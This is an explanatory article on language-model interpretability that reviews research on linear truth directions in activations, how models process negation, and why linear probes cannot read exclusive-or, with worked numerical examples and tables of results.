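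They also built a classifier, TTPD, that uses t_G and a separate direction for polarity, because the best threshold on t_G differs slightly between affirmative and negated statements. The table compares its accuracy with that of three other methods, all trained on simple factual statements. One of these, contrast-consistent search, needs only pairs of contradictory statements, without truth labels. The first column of results is for topics absent from the training data, and the second is for 104 clear lies and truthful replies that the model produced in role-plays, such as one in which an estate agent conceals a termite problem.

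| Method | New topics (%) | Role-play replies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9 ± 0.2 | 93.8 ± 1.5 |
| Logistic regression | 94.6 ± 0.7 | 79 ± 8 |
| Difference in means | 92.2 ± 0.4 | 90.5 ± 1.5 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 84.8 ± 6.4 | 73 ± 12 |

On new topics, logistic regression did as well as TTPD because its training data also included negated statements. TTPD's advantage appeared only on material that differed more from the training data. Some of TTPD's errors came from the threshold. It misclassified about 200 false city statements as true, although t_G separated them perfectly from the true ones.

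True and false comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", separated along t_G but not along the polarity-sensitive direction t_P. Bürger and colleagues take this to mean that the model does not treat every sentence as either affirmative or negated. They did not test whether changing an activation along either direction changes the model's output.

### How the directions change with depth, training and prompt

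LLaMA3-8B has 32 layers, and the choice of layer 12 matters. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at every layer of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4, probes trained on affirmative city statements were almost perfect on new affirmative statements, but their AUROC on negated ones was about 0 through layer 10. In the middle layers, the probes began to classify negated statements correctly.

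The equation explains this reversal. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and t_G for about 10%. If the two directions are orthogonal, these shares are proportional to their squared lengths, so t_P was about twice as long as t_G, as in the example above. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, which makes the affirmative and negated directions roughly orthogonal. After layer 12, t_G became dominant and t_P's share shrank. This matches the sequence that Marks and Tegmark saw, in which the affirmative and negated directions were first opposite, then orthogonal, then aligned. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure is a transitional stage in the model's processing.

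*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports a similar result in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, using true and false facts, each written in affirmative and negated form. At layer 14, the cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415. The affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on held-out affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where the general direction reached 0.954.

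Training matters as well as depth. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with later versions that were given supervised fine-tuning on example responses. Two thirds of the way through the layers of the base models, a probe trained on simple statements still gave true negated statements lower average scores than false ones, by 1.28 standard deviations in OLMo 2 and 1.43 in Apertus. After fine-tuning, the true ones scored higher, by 0.69 and 3.05 standard deviations. The base models also answered "False" to almost every negated statement, though the study did not test whether individual answers matched the probe's scores.

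The truth direction even depends on the prompt. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and trained new probes. For simple facts, these were almost orthogonal to probes trained on the bare statements, although probes trained with differently worded questions closely agreed with one another. Probes trained on simpler statements could also fail on harder ones. A probe trained on claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" had an AUROC of only 0.57 on similar claims about lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so truth was partly readable there, but along a different direction.

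These results establish a general truth direction for simple facts in the middle and later layers of several models. They provide little evidence about whether "false" is the opposite of "true", because that opposition is built into the equation. When a dataset has equal numbers of true and false statements, subtracting the overall average always makes the averages of the two groups exact opposites, however the model represents them. For example, if the true statements average (5, 1) and the false ones (3, 1), the overall average is (4, 1), and subtracting it gives (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Testing for opposition requires at least one more kind of statement.

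### Statements that are neither true nor false

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) adds a third class, "neither", to true and false. Its statements cover the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words, each in affirmative and negated form. The "neither" statements use invented names, for example "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A model should have learned nothing about these names, so it should have no grounds for accepting or rejecting the statements. The study, accepted at the EMNLP 2026 conference, covers 16 open models from four families, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

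Most truth probes read the activation over the last token. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that the relevant information may be elsewhere in the sentence, so their method, sAwMIL, uses every token. It builds on the support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap. It finds the "is-true" direction at one layer as follows.

1. It treats each sentence as a bag of activations, one per token. Bags from true statements are positive, and bags from false and "neither" statements are negative.
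2. It trains an SVM on the bags. A positive bag needs only one or a few high-scoring tokens, while every token in a negative bag should score low.
3. It relabels the tokens. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", only "Latvia" completes the claim, so only tokens from that part can become positive examples, and only if they scored highly in the previous step. All other tokens become negative examples.
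4. It trains an ordinary SVM on the relabelled tokens. The weights of this SVM are the is-true direction.

The same procedure gives an "is-false" and an "is-neither" direction. Another step converts the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Conformal prediction, a calibration method, then uses held-out examples to produce a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability.

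Averaged over the 16 models, the cosine between the is-true and is-false directions was well above −1, and it was less negative for sAwMIL than for an SVM trained only on last tokens. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also report the pair's effective rank, which is 1 when two vectors lie on one line and 2 when they are equally long and at right angles. It was 1.73 for the SVM and 1.93 for sAwMIL. If the vectors are equally long, these values correspond to cosines of about −0.8 and −0.5 under the most common definition of effective rank, and to cosines closer to zero under other definitions.

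One activation can pass both probes at once when the cosine between them is −0.5, as it is for the three traffic-light colours. The combined classifier rules this out only at the read-out, because its three probabilities must sum to 1.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad direct the result against an assumption that they attribute to earlier truth probes. For a statement S, the assumption is

P(S) = 1 − P(not-S),

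where P is the degree to which the model's stored knowledge supports a statement. If a model has no information about Staakess, the support might be 0.1 for the statement about it and 0.1 for its negation. The equation would force the negation up to 0.9. In the three-way scheme, S is true if its own support passes a threshold, false if the support for not-S does, and neither if both fall short.

The axioms of probability require P(S) and P(not-S) to add up to 1, so the objection works only if P means support. A single axis could also represent ignorance as the midpoint between true and false, where S and not-S each have a probability of ½. The positions of the "neither" statements on the axis are therefore better evidence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added a "neither" output to several two-class probes, used whenever the calibrated set did not contain exactly one of the two labels. The probes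 still often classified statements about invented names confidently as true or false, so such statements evidently do not gather at the midpoint.

A probe may separate the invented statements from the true and false ones by detecting unfamiliar names, such as "Staakess" and "Marbate", without representing anything about the status of the claim. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that the invented statements need further validation as a substitute for real gaps in a model's knowledge. A fact dated after the model's training ended would be a better test, since all its words could be familiar.

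### Could the method explain the missing opposition?

A cosine of −0.5 between is-true and is-false can arise even if the model places true and false at exactly opposite ends of an axis. Suppose true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and "neither" statements at (0, 1.73). The is-true probe separates true statements from the other two groups, whose average is (−0.5, 0.87). Subtracting that average from (1, 0) gives an is-true direction of (1.5, −0.87). By symmetry, the is-false direction is (−1.5, −0.87). Their dot product is −2.25 + 0.75 = −1.5 and each has a squared length of 3, so the cosine is −0.5. An SVM gives the same two directions here. The cosine is above −1 because both directions tilt away from the "neither" group.

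If the "neither" statements lay at (0, 0) instead, the two directions would be exactly opposite. A cosine above −1 may therefore show only that the "neither" statements lie off the line between true and false.

The design of sAwMIL adds another component shared by the is-true and is-false directions. Its negative examples include tokens from unfinished claims, such as "The city of", so both probes have to distinguish completed claims from unfinished ones. An SVM trained only on last tokens isn't trained on this distinction, so its directions should be more opposed, as the study found. Because sAwMIL generalises better, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead take its less opposed directions as a sign that models encode true and false as related concepts rather than polar opposites.

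Features unrelated to the classes can also tilt a probe, as the probe for "cat" had to tilt away from "happy". Marks and Tegmark point out that this happens with logistic regression, so its probe may classify well without pointing along the direction in which the model stores truth.

Their steering experiments illustrate the problem. They added truth directions to the activations of false statements about Spanish words, and measured how far this moved the model's verdict towards the one it gives for true statements, with 1 meaning all the way. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from a logistic probe trained on city statements moved the verdict by 0.13, while the difference between the average activations for true and false city statements, used as a probe direction, moved it by 0.77. Yet the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements with similar accuracy.

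Random error alone can have a large effect too. Let d be a true axis of length 1, and suppose the is-true probe comes out as d + e₁ and the is-false probe as −d + e₂, where the errors e₁ and e₂ also have length 1 and are perpendicular to d and to each other. The cosine between the probes is again −0.5. Training the is-true probe twice on separate halves of the data would reveal this error, because the two versions would have a cosine of only +0.5. An is-true and an is-false probe count as non-opposed only if their cosine is further from −1 than the cosine between repeated is-true probes is from +1.

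Steering could provide stronger evidence than angles. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad changed the activation just before the end of unfinished statements such as "The city of Riga is in", moving it forwards or backwards along a direction. They compared the effect on the correct ending with that on a random ending of the same length. At the strongest setting, the standardised difference was 0.439 for sAwMIL's is-true direction, 0.411 for TTPD and 0.155 for a difference-in-means probe. The models therefore use the is-true direction to some extent. They did not include the is-false direction in this comparison. Steering towards is-false should have the same effect as steering away from is-true if truth and falsehood lie on one axis, and a different effect if they are separate.

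For now, the three-way study gives good reason to reject a single axis with "neither" in the middle. True and false statements about familiar things could still be opposite when the "neither" statements are set aside.

### How a truth direction can arise in training

Language models learn to predict text that nobody has labeled as true or false. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that truth is still useful for prediction because an article that has made one false claim is more likely to make another. Among the clearly labeled events in a collection of 2,913 news articles, annotators had marked 2.1% as certainly not having happened. Two events from the same article both had this label 0.09% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance.

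To study the effect in isolation, they trained small transformers on sequences of four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, such as "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Each subject has one correct attribute. Both attributes in a sequence are correct with probability ρ, and both are random otherwise. A model can predict the last token better if it uses the first pair to infer whether the sequence's attributes are correct or random.

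The simplest version has one layer, which compares the attribute in the text with the one the model has memorised. Given the subject, the layer adds a vector for the correct attribute and subtracts a vector for the subject itself. Given the attribute, it adds a vector for the matching subject and subtracts a vector for the attribute itself. These four vectors cancel if the pair is correct, but they all remain if it is wrong, which makes the activation longer.

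A linear probe cannot detect the difference in length directly, because the leftover vectors point in different directions for different pairs. The normalisation step makes the difference detectable by dividing the activation by its length. In a simplified calculation, the activation contains one vector for the current token and one for its position, each of length 1. For a correct pair, these are the only vectors, so the length is √2, and after normalisation the component along the position vector is 1/√2 = 0.71. For a wrong pair, four more perpendicular vectors of length 1 raise the length to √6, and the component falls to 0.41. A probe along the position vector with a threshold of 0.56 therefore separates correct pairs from wrong ones. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, without normalisation, no linear probe can do so at this point in their one-layer model.

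True and false statements have values of the same sign along the position vector, but the values for false statements are smaller. Subtracting the average gives them opposite signs. A model can therefore have a direction that accurately separates true from false statements without storing falsehood as negative truth.

A version of the model with all weights trainable learned in two phases. With ρ = 0.99 and 512 subjects, it memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches of training data, and then predicted them with near certainty even after a false pair. A linear truth direction appeared quite abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and at about the same time the model became less confident after false pairs. When Ravfogel and colleagues removed all false sequences from the training data, this version developed no truth direction.

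Small transformers trained on pairs of English sentences with matching truth values went through the same two phases. The much larger pre-trained Llama-3-8B behaved consistently with the hypothesis. It gave the correct ending of the next sentence a probability 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference between the average true and false activations at layer 11 tended to raise that probability again. Neither result shows that Llama acquired its truth direction the way the small model did, and Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one of several possible routes.

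The toy model contains one simple constraint, which is that each subject has exactly one correct attribute. Ravfogel and colleagues list the richer constraints that it leaves out. One is transitivity: if A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C. Another is mutual exclusion between predicates, such as being alive and being dead. A third is restrictions on type, since only a place such as a country or a region can have a capital. The mechanism checks each claim against memory but never compares two claims with each other, so it cannot detect that "Ada is alive" and "Ada is dead" conflict.

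The toy language also has no word for "not". Its truth direction measures whether a subject and an attribute belong together, as t_P does in Bürger and colleagues' equation. "Paris is not in France" would score as true on this measure because Paris and France match. The toy model could therefore explain the affirmative truth direction, but not the general one that appears in the middle layers of real models.

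## How models process the word "not"

To continue "A substance that is not a gas is a", a language model has to combine "not" with the phrase it negates. Experiments on current models suggest that "not" shifts the activations in much the same direction whatever the sentence negates, and that later layers determine what to rule out, often unsuccessfully. The simplest vector method would instead flip a sign, making "not gas" the negative of "gas".

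### Sign flips, directions and matrices

Something that is not a gas is probably a liquid or a solid, so "not gas" should still be about states of matter. Flipping the sign of the whole "gas" vector loses this connection. Suppose the vector is the sum of a vector s for states of matter and a separate part g, as in Park and colleagues' account of hierarchies. "Liquid" and "solid" share s, and their separate parts lie 120 degrees from g. All these parts have length 1, and s is at right angles to the others. Adding −s − g to an activation changes the score of "gas" by −2, those of "liquid" and "solid" by −½, and that of an unrelated word such as "Tuesday" by 0. The score of "Tuesday" therefore rises relative to those of all three states of matter. Adding s − g instead raises the scores of "liquid" and "solid" by 1½ and leaves those of "gas" and "Tuesday" unchanged, which is much closer to what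 "not gas" means.

Hermann, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2013), in *"Not not bad" is not "bad"*, proposed a partial flip of this kind but did not test it experimentally. In their scheme, "blue" and "not blue" share the part of the vector that represents the domain, colour, and differ in the part that represents the value. Negation multiplies the value by −μ, where μ is between 0 and 1, because "not bad" is weaker praise than "good". If "bad" has a value of −1 and μ is 0.5, "not bad" has a value of 0.5 and "not not bad" has −0.25. A plain sign flip would make "not not bad" identical to "bad". The word "not" acts only as a matrix that transforms the vector of the phrase it negates.

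Another objection to sign flips comes from CLIP, a model that places images and captions in one space and compares them by cosine similarity. "Not a giraffe" and "not a violin" both fit most photographs, so the two captions should be more similar than "a giraffe" and "a violin". But flipping both signs leaves the similarity unchanged, because (−x) · (−y) = x · y. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) includes this greater similarity between negated captions among three conditions for representing negation, and proves that CLIP's geometry cannot meet all three, even if the concepts are evenly spread through the space.

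A fixed vector n for "not" fails for a different reason. If a model added n for every negated phrase and read the next word directly from the sum, n would always change the score of "dog" relative to "frog" by the same amount. But the change should favour "dog" after "an animal that is not an amphibian" and "frog" after "an animal that is not a mammal", which no single vector can do.

A matrix can represent "not" because its effect depends on the vector it multiplies. In *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*, Andreas and Klein (2017) found such a matrix for a small recurrent network, which processes its input one item at a time. The network played a game in which a speaker sees up to 20 objects, some of them marked as targets, and sends a list of 64 numbers to a listener, who has to pick out the targets. Andreas and Klein collected pairs of messages whose effects on the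 listener matched a human description and its negation, such as "green" and "not green", then fitted a single matrix to turn the first message of each pair into the second.

On new messages, the listener's decisions after the transformation matched logical negation for 97% of objects. They matched for every object in 81% of scenes, and for 45% of messages they matched in every scene tested. The transformation was roughly a reflection through a central point, a sign flip measured from that point rather than from zero. A reflection suits this game because negating a description only requires the listener to swap "yes" and "no" for each object. A language model processing "not" also has to stay on topic and find a suitable alternative.

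A transformer also has to apply the matrix only when "not" is present. It can't do this by adding separate contributions from "not" and "gas", for the same reason that a fixed vector fails, so at least one nonlinear step has to combine them.

### Sensitive to "not", but often wrong

In *How Language Models Process Negation* (ICML 2026), Zhou, Zhou and colleagues looked for such a step in base models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. They put each of 162 questions into four formats, which gave 648 pairs of prompts. In one pair, the positive prompt is "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a", and the negated prompt replaces "indeed" with "not". The correct answer is "frog" for the positive prompt and "dog" for the negated one. A model counts as accurate on a prompt if it scores the correct answer above the other one.

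Zhou and colleagues also measured sensitivity, the share of pairs in which "not" moves the scores in the right direction, even if the model's answer is still wrong. Suppose "dog" scores 6 points below "frog" after the positive prompt and 1 point below it after the negated prompt. The model gets the negated prompt wrong, but the pair counts toward sensitivity because the gap shrank.

| Model | Accuracy, positive (%) | Accuracy, negated (%) | Sensitivity (%) | Accuracy, negated, without late attention (%) |
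|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

The models chose the correct answer to negated prompts about half the time, but they almost always responded to "not". Some of this sensitivity may come from "indeed", which could strengthen the positive answer.

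The last column shows the results after Zhou and colleagues blocked attention in the later layers to all earlier positions except the first token, which carries no meaning. Accuracy on negated prompts rose by 8 to 21 percentage points. They conclude that some late attention heads (the separate units that make up each layer's attention) act as shortcuts, promoting words associated with "amphibian", such as "frog", whether or not the prompt contains "not". The gains are somewhat inflated because, for each model, Zhou and colleagues report the result from whichever starting layer for the blocking worked best on the same prompts. Even in the best result, the model gets almost a third of the negated prompts wrong.

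### Suppressing "gas" or constructing "not gas"

Zhou and colleagues compare two hypotheses about the part of the computation that handles "not" correctly. In the suppression hypothesis, the model raises the scores of animals in general and then lowers the scores of amphibians. In the construction hypothesis, the model first builds a representation of "not an amphibian", which then raises the scores of dogs and cats.

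Both require information about "not" to reach the phrase it negates. By layer 4, a linear classifier on the activation at the phrase's last token distinguished negated prompts from positive ones almost perfectly. This is weak evidence that the model represents negation as a logical operation, since attention may only have copied the nearby word "not".

The next step happens near the middle of the network. In Llama-3.1-8B, blocking attention to the final position around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, but blocking it around layer 17 improved accuracy. Replacing attention outputs with those from the positive prompt also showed that the middle layers were important.

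Zhou and colleagues multiplied these layers' attention outputs by the model's output-word vectors, a method called the logit lens, to see which words each output directly promotes or suppresses. When the prompt excluded gases, attention promoted "solid". For "not in Asia" it promoted "America", and for places not near the ocean it promoted "inland". These outputs promote words related to the topic, while the negative of the vector for "gas" does not.

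A language model then checked the ten most promoted and ten most suppressed words at each layer from 10 to 18. In over 80% of prompts, at least one layer promoted a word related to "not Y", where Y is the negated phrase. In over 30%, at least one layer suppressed a word related to Y itself. Both kinds of evidence peaked at layer 14. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models use both mechanisms and that construction matters more.

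The 80% figure comes from a lenient test. A prompt passes if even one of 90 words is suitable, and the words accepted include "remaining" for "not biodegradable". A suitable word also need not result from negation, since "solid" is closely associated with "gas" anyway. Running the same check on the positive prompts would show how often such words appear without "not".

There is less evidence from later layers. Zhou and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break down the output of the MLPs, the parts of each layer that transform every position separately and nonlinearly. They inspected about 20 prompts by hand and, in 8 of them, found interpretable features that promote the negated concept. For materials that are not gases at room temperature, one feature promoted "metal" and "silver". Most of the words these features suppressed made no sense, which fits the view that construction dominates.

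The mechanism's location may differ between models and datasets. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) traced the much smaller GPT-2's sensitivity to negation mainly to a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6. Disabling these heads made the model less sensitive to negation on the study's own sentences but slightly more sensitive on an outside dataset.

### Repeating the excluded answer

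*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) tested a harder kind of exclusion. "What is not the capital of Spain?" excludes Madrid without mentioning it, so the model has to infer which answer to avoid. The dataset contains 105,048 pairs of prompts about facts, multi-step reasoning and images, and uses "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" for negation.

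The table shows how often each model repeated its original answer after negation, counting only questions it first answered correctly. The last column shows how often a changed answer was of the right kind, such as a city when the question asks about a capital.

| Model | Repeated answer (%) | Changed answer of the right kind (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 60.9 | 94.3 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 52.6 | 96.8 |
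| Gemma 3-27B | 37.4 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.1 | 96.6 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 71.1 | 87.2 |
| OLMo 3-7B | 54.0 | 93.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0 | 95.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7 | 95.3 |

GPT-5.6 Luna graded the answers, including its own, but its grades for Gemma 3-12B's answers agreed with human annotators in 96% of decisions. Some repeated answers may also be reasonable guesses about what the user meant, because people seldom ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a model may treat the "not" as a typing error.

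Two patterns suggest that misreading does not fully explain the repetition. The open models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. They were also more likely to repeat it when it was the answer they gave most often to negated questions of the same type, a pattern that held in 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark.

### A shared negation direction

Yoon and colleagues looked for the effect of negation in the activation at the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts its answer. For each pair of original and negated questions, they subtracted the original's activation from the negated question's. At layer 22 of Gemma 3-12B, these differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 with their mean.

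Most of the difference that negation makes is the same for every question. If each difference consists of a shared vector and a remainder at right angles to it, a cosine of 0.853 means that the shared vector accounts for 0.853², or 73%, of the squared length. If negation instead flipped the sign of the answer's vector, the difference would be −2 times that vector and would point in different directions for Madrid and blue.

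A similar pattern appears in models that match images with text. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) measured how a caption's vector moves when "X" becomes "not X". The movements for different concepts had an average cosine of 0.62 with each other. The typical movement was 31% as long as the caption's vector, compared with 200% if "not" had flipped the vector's sign.

To test whether Gemma uses the shared direction, Yoon and colleagues subtracted the average difference from the activation at the last token of negated prompts. They included only prompts for which the model had given a suitable alternative answer. This restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The direction therefore has a causal role, but removing it often fails to undo the negation.

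The effect varies between models. Subtracting the direction at layer 18 of Gemma 3-4B raised the share of original answers from 13.8% to 40.1%. At layer 24, the share rose from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen3.5-9B but only from 19.6% to 19.7% in Llama 3.1-8B. Layer 24 was a poor choice for Llama, where the effect peaks at layer 13. By layer 24, later stages of the computation may already have used the signal. In a separate test at layer 14, subtracting the direction moved Llama's relative preference between the two answers 21% of the way back to its value without negation.

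The negation signal also reaches the last token by an indirect route. Yoon and colleagues patched the attention paths between groups of words in Gemma 3-12B. The direct path from the negation to the last token had almost no effect. Negation mainly affected words such as "the capital of" in layers 8 to 11, and these words then affected the last token in layers 22 to 25.

### How the model arrives at another answer

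After the signal has reached the last token, Yoon and colleagues find three changes in Gemma 3-12B.

Some attention heads carry less information from the words that determine the original answer, such as "Spain". When the model successfully changed its answer, one head's attention to such words fell from 36.3% to 8.6%. This head alone has a small effect, since restoring the information it normally carries from those words raised the log-probability of the original answer by only 0.13.

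Other heads attend more to words that describe the kind of answer required, such as "the capital of". Their outputs promote many answers of that kind, which helps explain why changed answers are usually cities when the question asks for a city. At least one of these heads also affects the choice between candidates. Removing its output raised the log-probability of the original answer by 1.47 and lowered that of the alternative by 0.49, although both are of the right kind.

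Finally, some MLP neurons promote particular alternatives, such as Paris. Yoon and colleagues restored 256 of these neurons to the values they have without negation, which moved the model's relative preference for the two answers 24.7% of the way back. Restoring random neurons moved it 0.1%. Restoring the five heads whose attention changed most moved it 21.4%, and restoring both sets together moved it 35.2%. Much of the change therefore depends on other components.

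The alternative that the neurons promote depends surprisingly little on the answer being ruled out. Within a category such as cities or sports, negation shifted the preference between candidates in a similar direction even when the original answers differed. The shift favoured the answer the model gave most often to negated questions in that category. If that answer is Paris, the shift favours a correct answer to a negated question about Spain but a wrong one to a negated question about France.

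### Two accounts of suppression

Zhou and colleagues consider suppression the weaker of two mechanisms and attribute wrong answers to separate shortcut heads. Yoon and colleagues instead see suppression as central. They find that when the model repeats an answer, suppression is present but too weak, with the attention of the head described above falling only from 38.1% to 17.2%.

The disagreement may come partly from the difference in methods. When a head attends less to "Spain", it brings less support for Madrid to the last token but doesn't write anything that counts against Madrid. The logit lens would miss this kind of suppression because it shows only what an output directly promotes or suppresses. Interventions can detect it because they measure the effect of restoring the missing information.

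The tasks also differ in how many alternatives the negation leaves. In Zhou and colleagues' prompts, "not gas" leaves a few familiar alternatives that a model can represent directly, which makes construction easier. Avoiding a specific answer matters more in Yoon and colleagues' prompts, because "not the capital of Spain" leaves every city but one, and no particular concept stands for all of them.

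Yoon and colleagues also doubled the changes that negation causes in the 256 neurons, which were chosen because they favour the alternative answer. The original answer's log-probability fell by 8.26, while the alternative's fell by 1.06 instead of rising. These neurons therefore work largely by suppressing the original answer rather than promoting the alternative.

The two explanations of failure could also be compatible. Zhou and colleagues' shortcut heads still support the positive answer after "not". They may be the kind of heads Yoon and colleagues describe, whose attention to the relevant words has not fallen far enough. Blocking late attention would improve accuracy whether or not they are. Both studies include a version of Llama 3.1-8B, so researchers could settle the question by applying both sets of methods to the same prompts.

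### What the direction carries

The shared direction encodes that something should be excluded, but very little about what. Later nonlinear steps can supply the rest, as an invented model shows. Each city has a support s from the question, and the negation signal n is 1 if the question contains "not" and 0 otherwise. The city's score is ReLU(s − 2n), which is never negative, and Paris gets an extra 0.5n because it is the model's default alternative. The table shows the scores when n is 1.

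| Negated question | Support for the original answer | Madrid | Paris | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not the capital of Spain | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Paris |
| Not the capital of Spain, with a more confident model | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | Madrid |
| Not the capital of France | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Paris |

The signal is the same in all three rows, and it suppresses whichever city the question supports. Without ReLU, the signal would subtract 2 from every city, and Madrid would stay ahead of Paris in the first row. The other two rows reproduce the failures that Yoon and colleagues found, in which the original answer has too much support or is also the favourite alternative.

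In real models, the cause of the first kind of failure is less certain. Yoon and colleagues measured how strongly the heads that retrieve the original answer support it when the question contains no negation. This support was not stronger in the cases where the model later repeated the answer. The extra confidence may therefore come from elsewhere in the network.

Whether a prompt contains "not" can be read from the activations, and at least the Gemma models use the shared direction when they change their answers. Nothing guarantees that a model excludes the original answer, which can still score highest if the correction is too small. Yoon and colleagues therefore trained Gemma 3-12B to make larger corrections. For each negated question, they measured how "not" changed the scores of all possible next tokens, then multiplied that change until another token outscored the original by a set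 margin. Training the model to match the resulting scores raised the share of changed answers from 58% to 97% on new questions from the benchmark used for training, and from 47% to 85% on the other five.

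## And, or, exclusive or

A model that represents the truth of two claims may also need to judge whether both are true, at least one is, or exactly one is. A single linear threshold on the two truth values can compute the first two but not the third. Researchers have nevertheless found that linear probes can recover "exactly one" from language models, often for pairs of unrelated features. This finding also exposes a flaw in a well-known method for locating truth directions by their logic alone.

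### What one threshold can compute

Suppose features a and b are each 1 when present and 0 when absent, and linear probes recover both. A weighted sum of the two probes' scores is also the score of a linear probe. A linear probe can therefore read any rule of the form "w₁a + w₂b is greater than t".

| Rule | Weighted sum | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| not a | −a | −½ |
| a and b | a + b | 1½ |
| a or b (or both) | a + b | ½ |
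| a but not b | a − b | ½ |

The cinema that requires a ticket and a minimum age is an example of the second row, and the smoke alarm is an example of the third. "And" and "or" use the same direction and differ only in the threshold.

Exclusive or (XOR, written a⊕b) is true when exactly one of a and b is true. A staircase light with a switch on each floor often works this way, so that flipping either switch changes it. For a threshold to compute XOR, four conditions would have to hold:

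- neither feature present: 0 ≤ t
- only a present: w₁ > t
- only b present: w₂ > t
- both present: w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the fourth condition. Therefore, no choice of weights and threshold computes XOR. In the plane, the two cases in which XOR is true lie at opposite corners of a square and the two false cases lie at the other corners, so no straight line separates the true cases from the false ones.

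A line can classify at most three of the four cases correctly, as the rule for "or" does. If all four cases are equally common, its accuracy is at most 75%, so an XOR probe has to beat 75% rather than 50% to be informative.

Of the 16 possible true/false rules for two features a and b, a linear threshold can compute all except XOR and its opposite. Rearranging the four combinations of a and b in the plane to make XOR readable makes another rule unreadable. For example, if a model stored a⊕b on one axis and b on the other, a linear probe could read XOR but not a, which is the XOR of the two stored values.

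These results assume that features are either on or off. If a and b vary evenly between 0 and 1 and count as present above ½, a linear threshold can't compute even "and" exactly, because both features are present in one quarter of the square of possible values, and no single line separates that quarter from the rest.

### A third direction

A model can get around the limit by computing XOR in a nonlinear step and storing the result c = a⊕b along a third direction. The other rules remain readable, some of them now as exact values:

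- a and b = (a + b − c)/2
- a or b = (a + b + c)/2
- a but not b = (a − b + c)/2

With XOR as the third coordinate, the four cases lie at (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0), the corners of a regular tetrahedron. A plane can separate any group of these corners from the rest, so all 16 rules can be read this way. The third direction could also store "a and b", because XOR equals a + b minus twice that value. A single unit can compute "a and b" as ReLU(a + b − 1).

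The number of directions a model needs grows quickly with the number of features. With n features there are 2ⁿ combinations, and a model needs 2ⁿ − 1 directions to make every possible rule readable. One suitable set consists of the n features and the XORs of every group of two or more, where the XOR of a group is true if an odd number of its members are true. Three features need 7 directions, 10 need 1,023, and 20 need over a million, far more than the dimensions of any residual stream mentioned so far. Even if a model has to make only these XORs readable, a known theorem shows that it needs about 2^(n/2) dimensions, which exceeds a million for 40 features. A model can use fewer dimensions if most combinations never occur, but no real model can make every XOR of hundreds of freely varying features readable.

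### Searching for truth by its logic

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find a truth direction without telling the probe which statements are true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the rule that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. They expected few other features in a language model to obey this rule.

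CCS starts with yes-or-no questions and writes two texts for each, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The most obvious difference between the activations for the two texts is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, CCS subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and treats the "No" texts in the same way. A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true. If the two probabilities are p⁺ and p⁻, training minimises the average of

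[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting ½, so the second term penalises it unless at least one probability is low. The pair (0.9, 0.1) has a loss of 0.01, the pair (0.5, 0.5) has a loss of 0.25, and the contradictory pair (0.9, 0.9) has a loss of 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45. The final answer to a question is "yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above ½.

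The loss does not determine which side of the direction is "true". Burns and colleagues report the better of the two possible labellings and suggest that conjunctions could in principle identify the correct one. A later benchmark, *OpenHalDet* (2026), uses labelled examples to choose between them.

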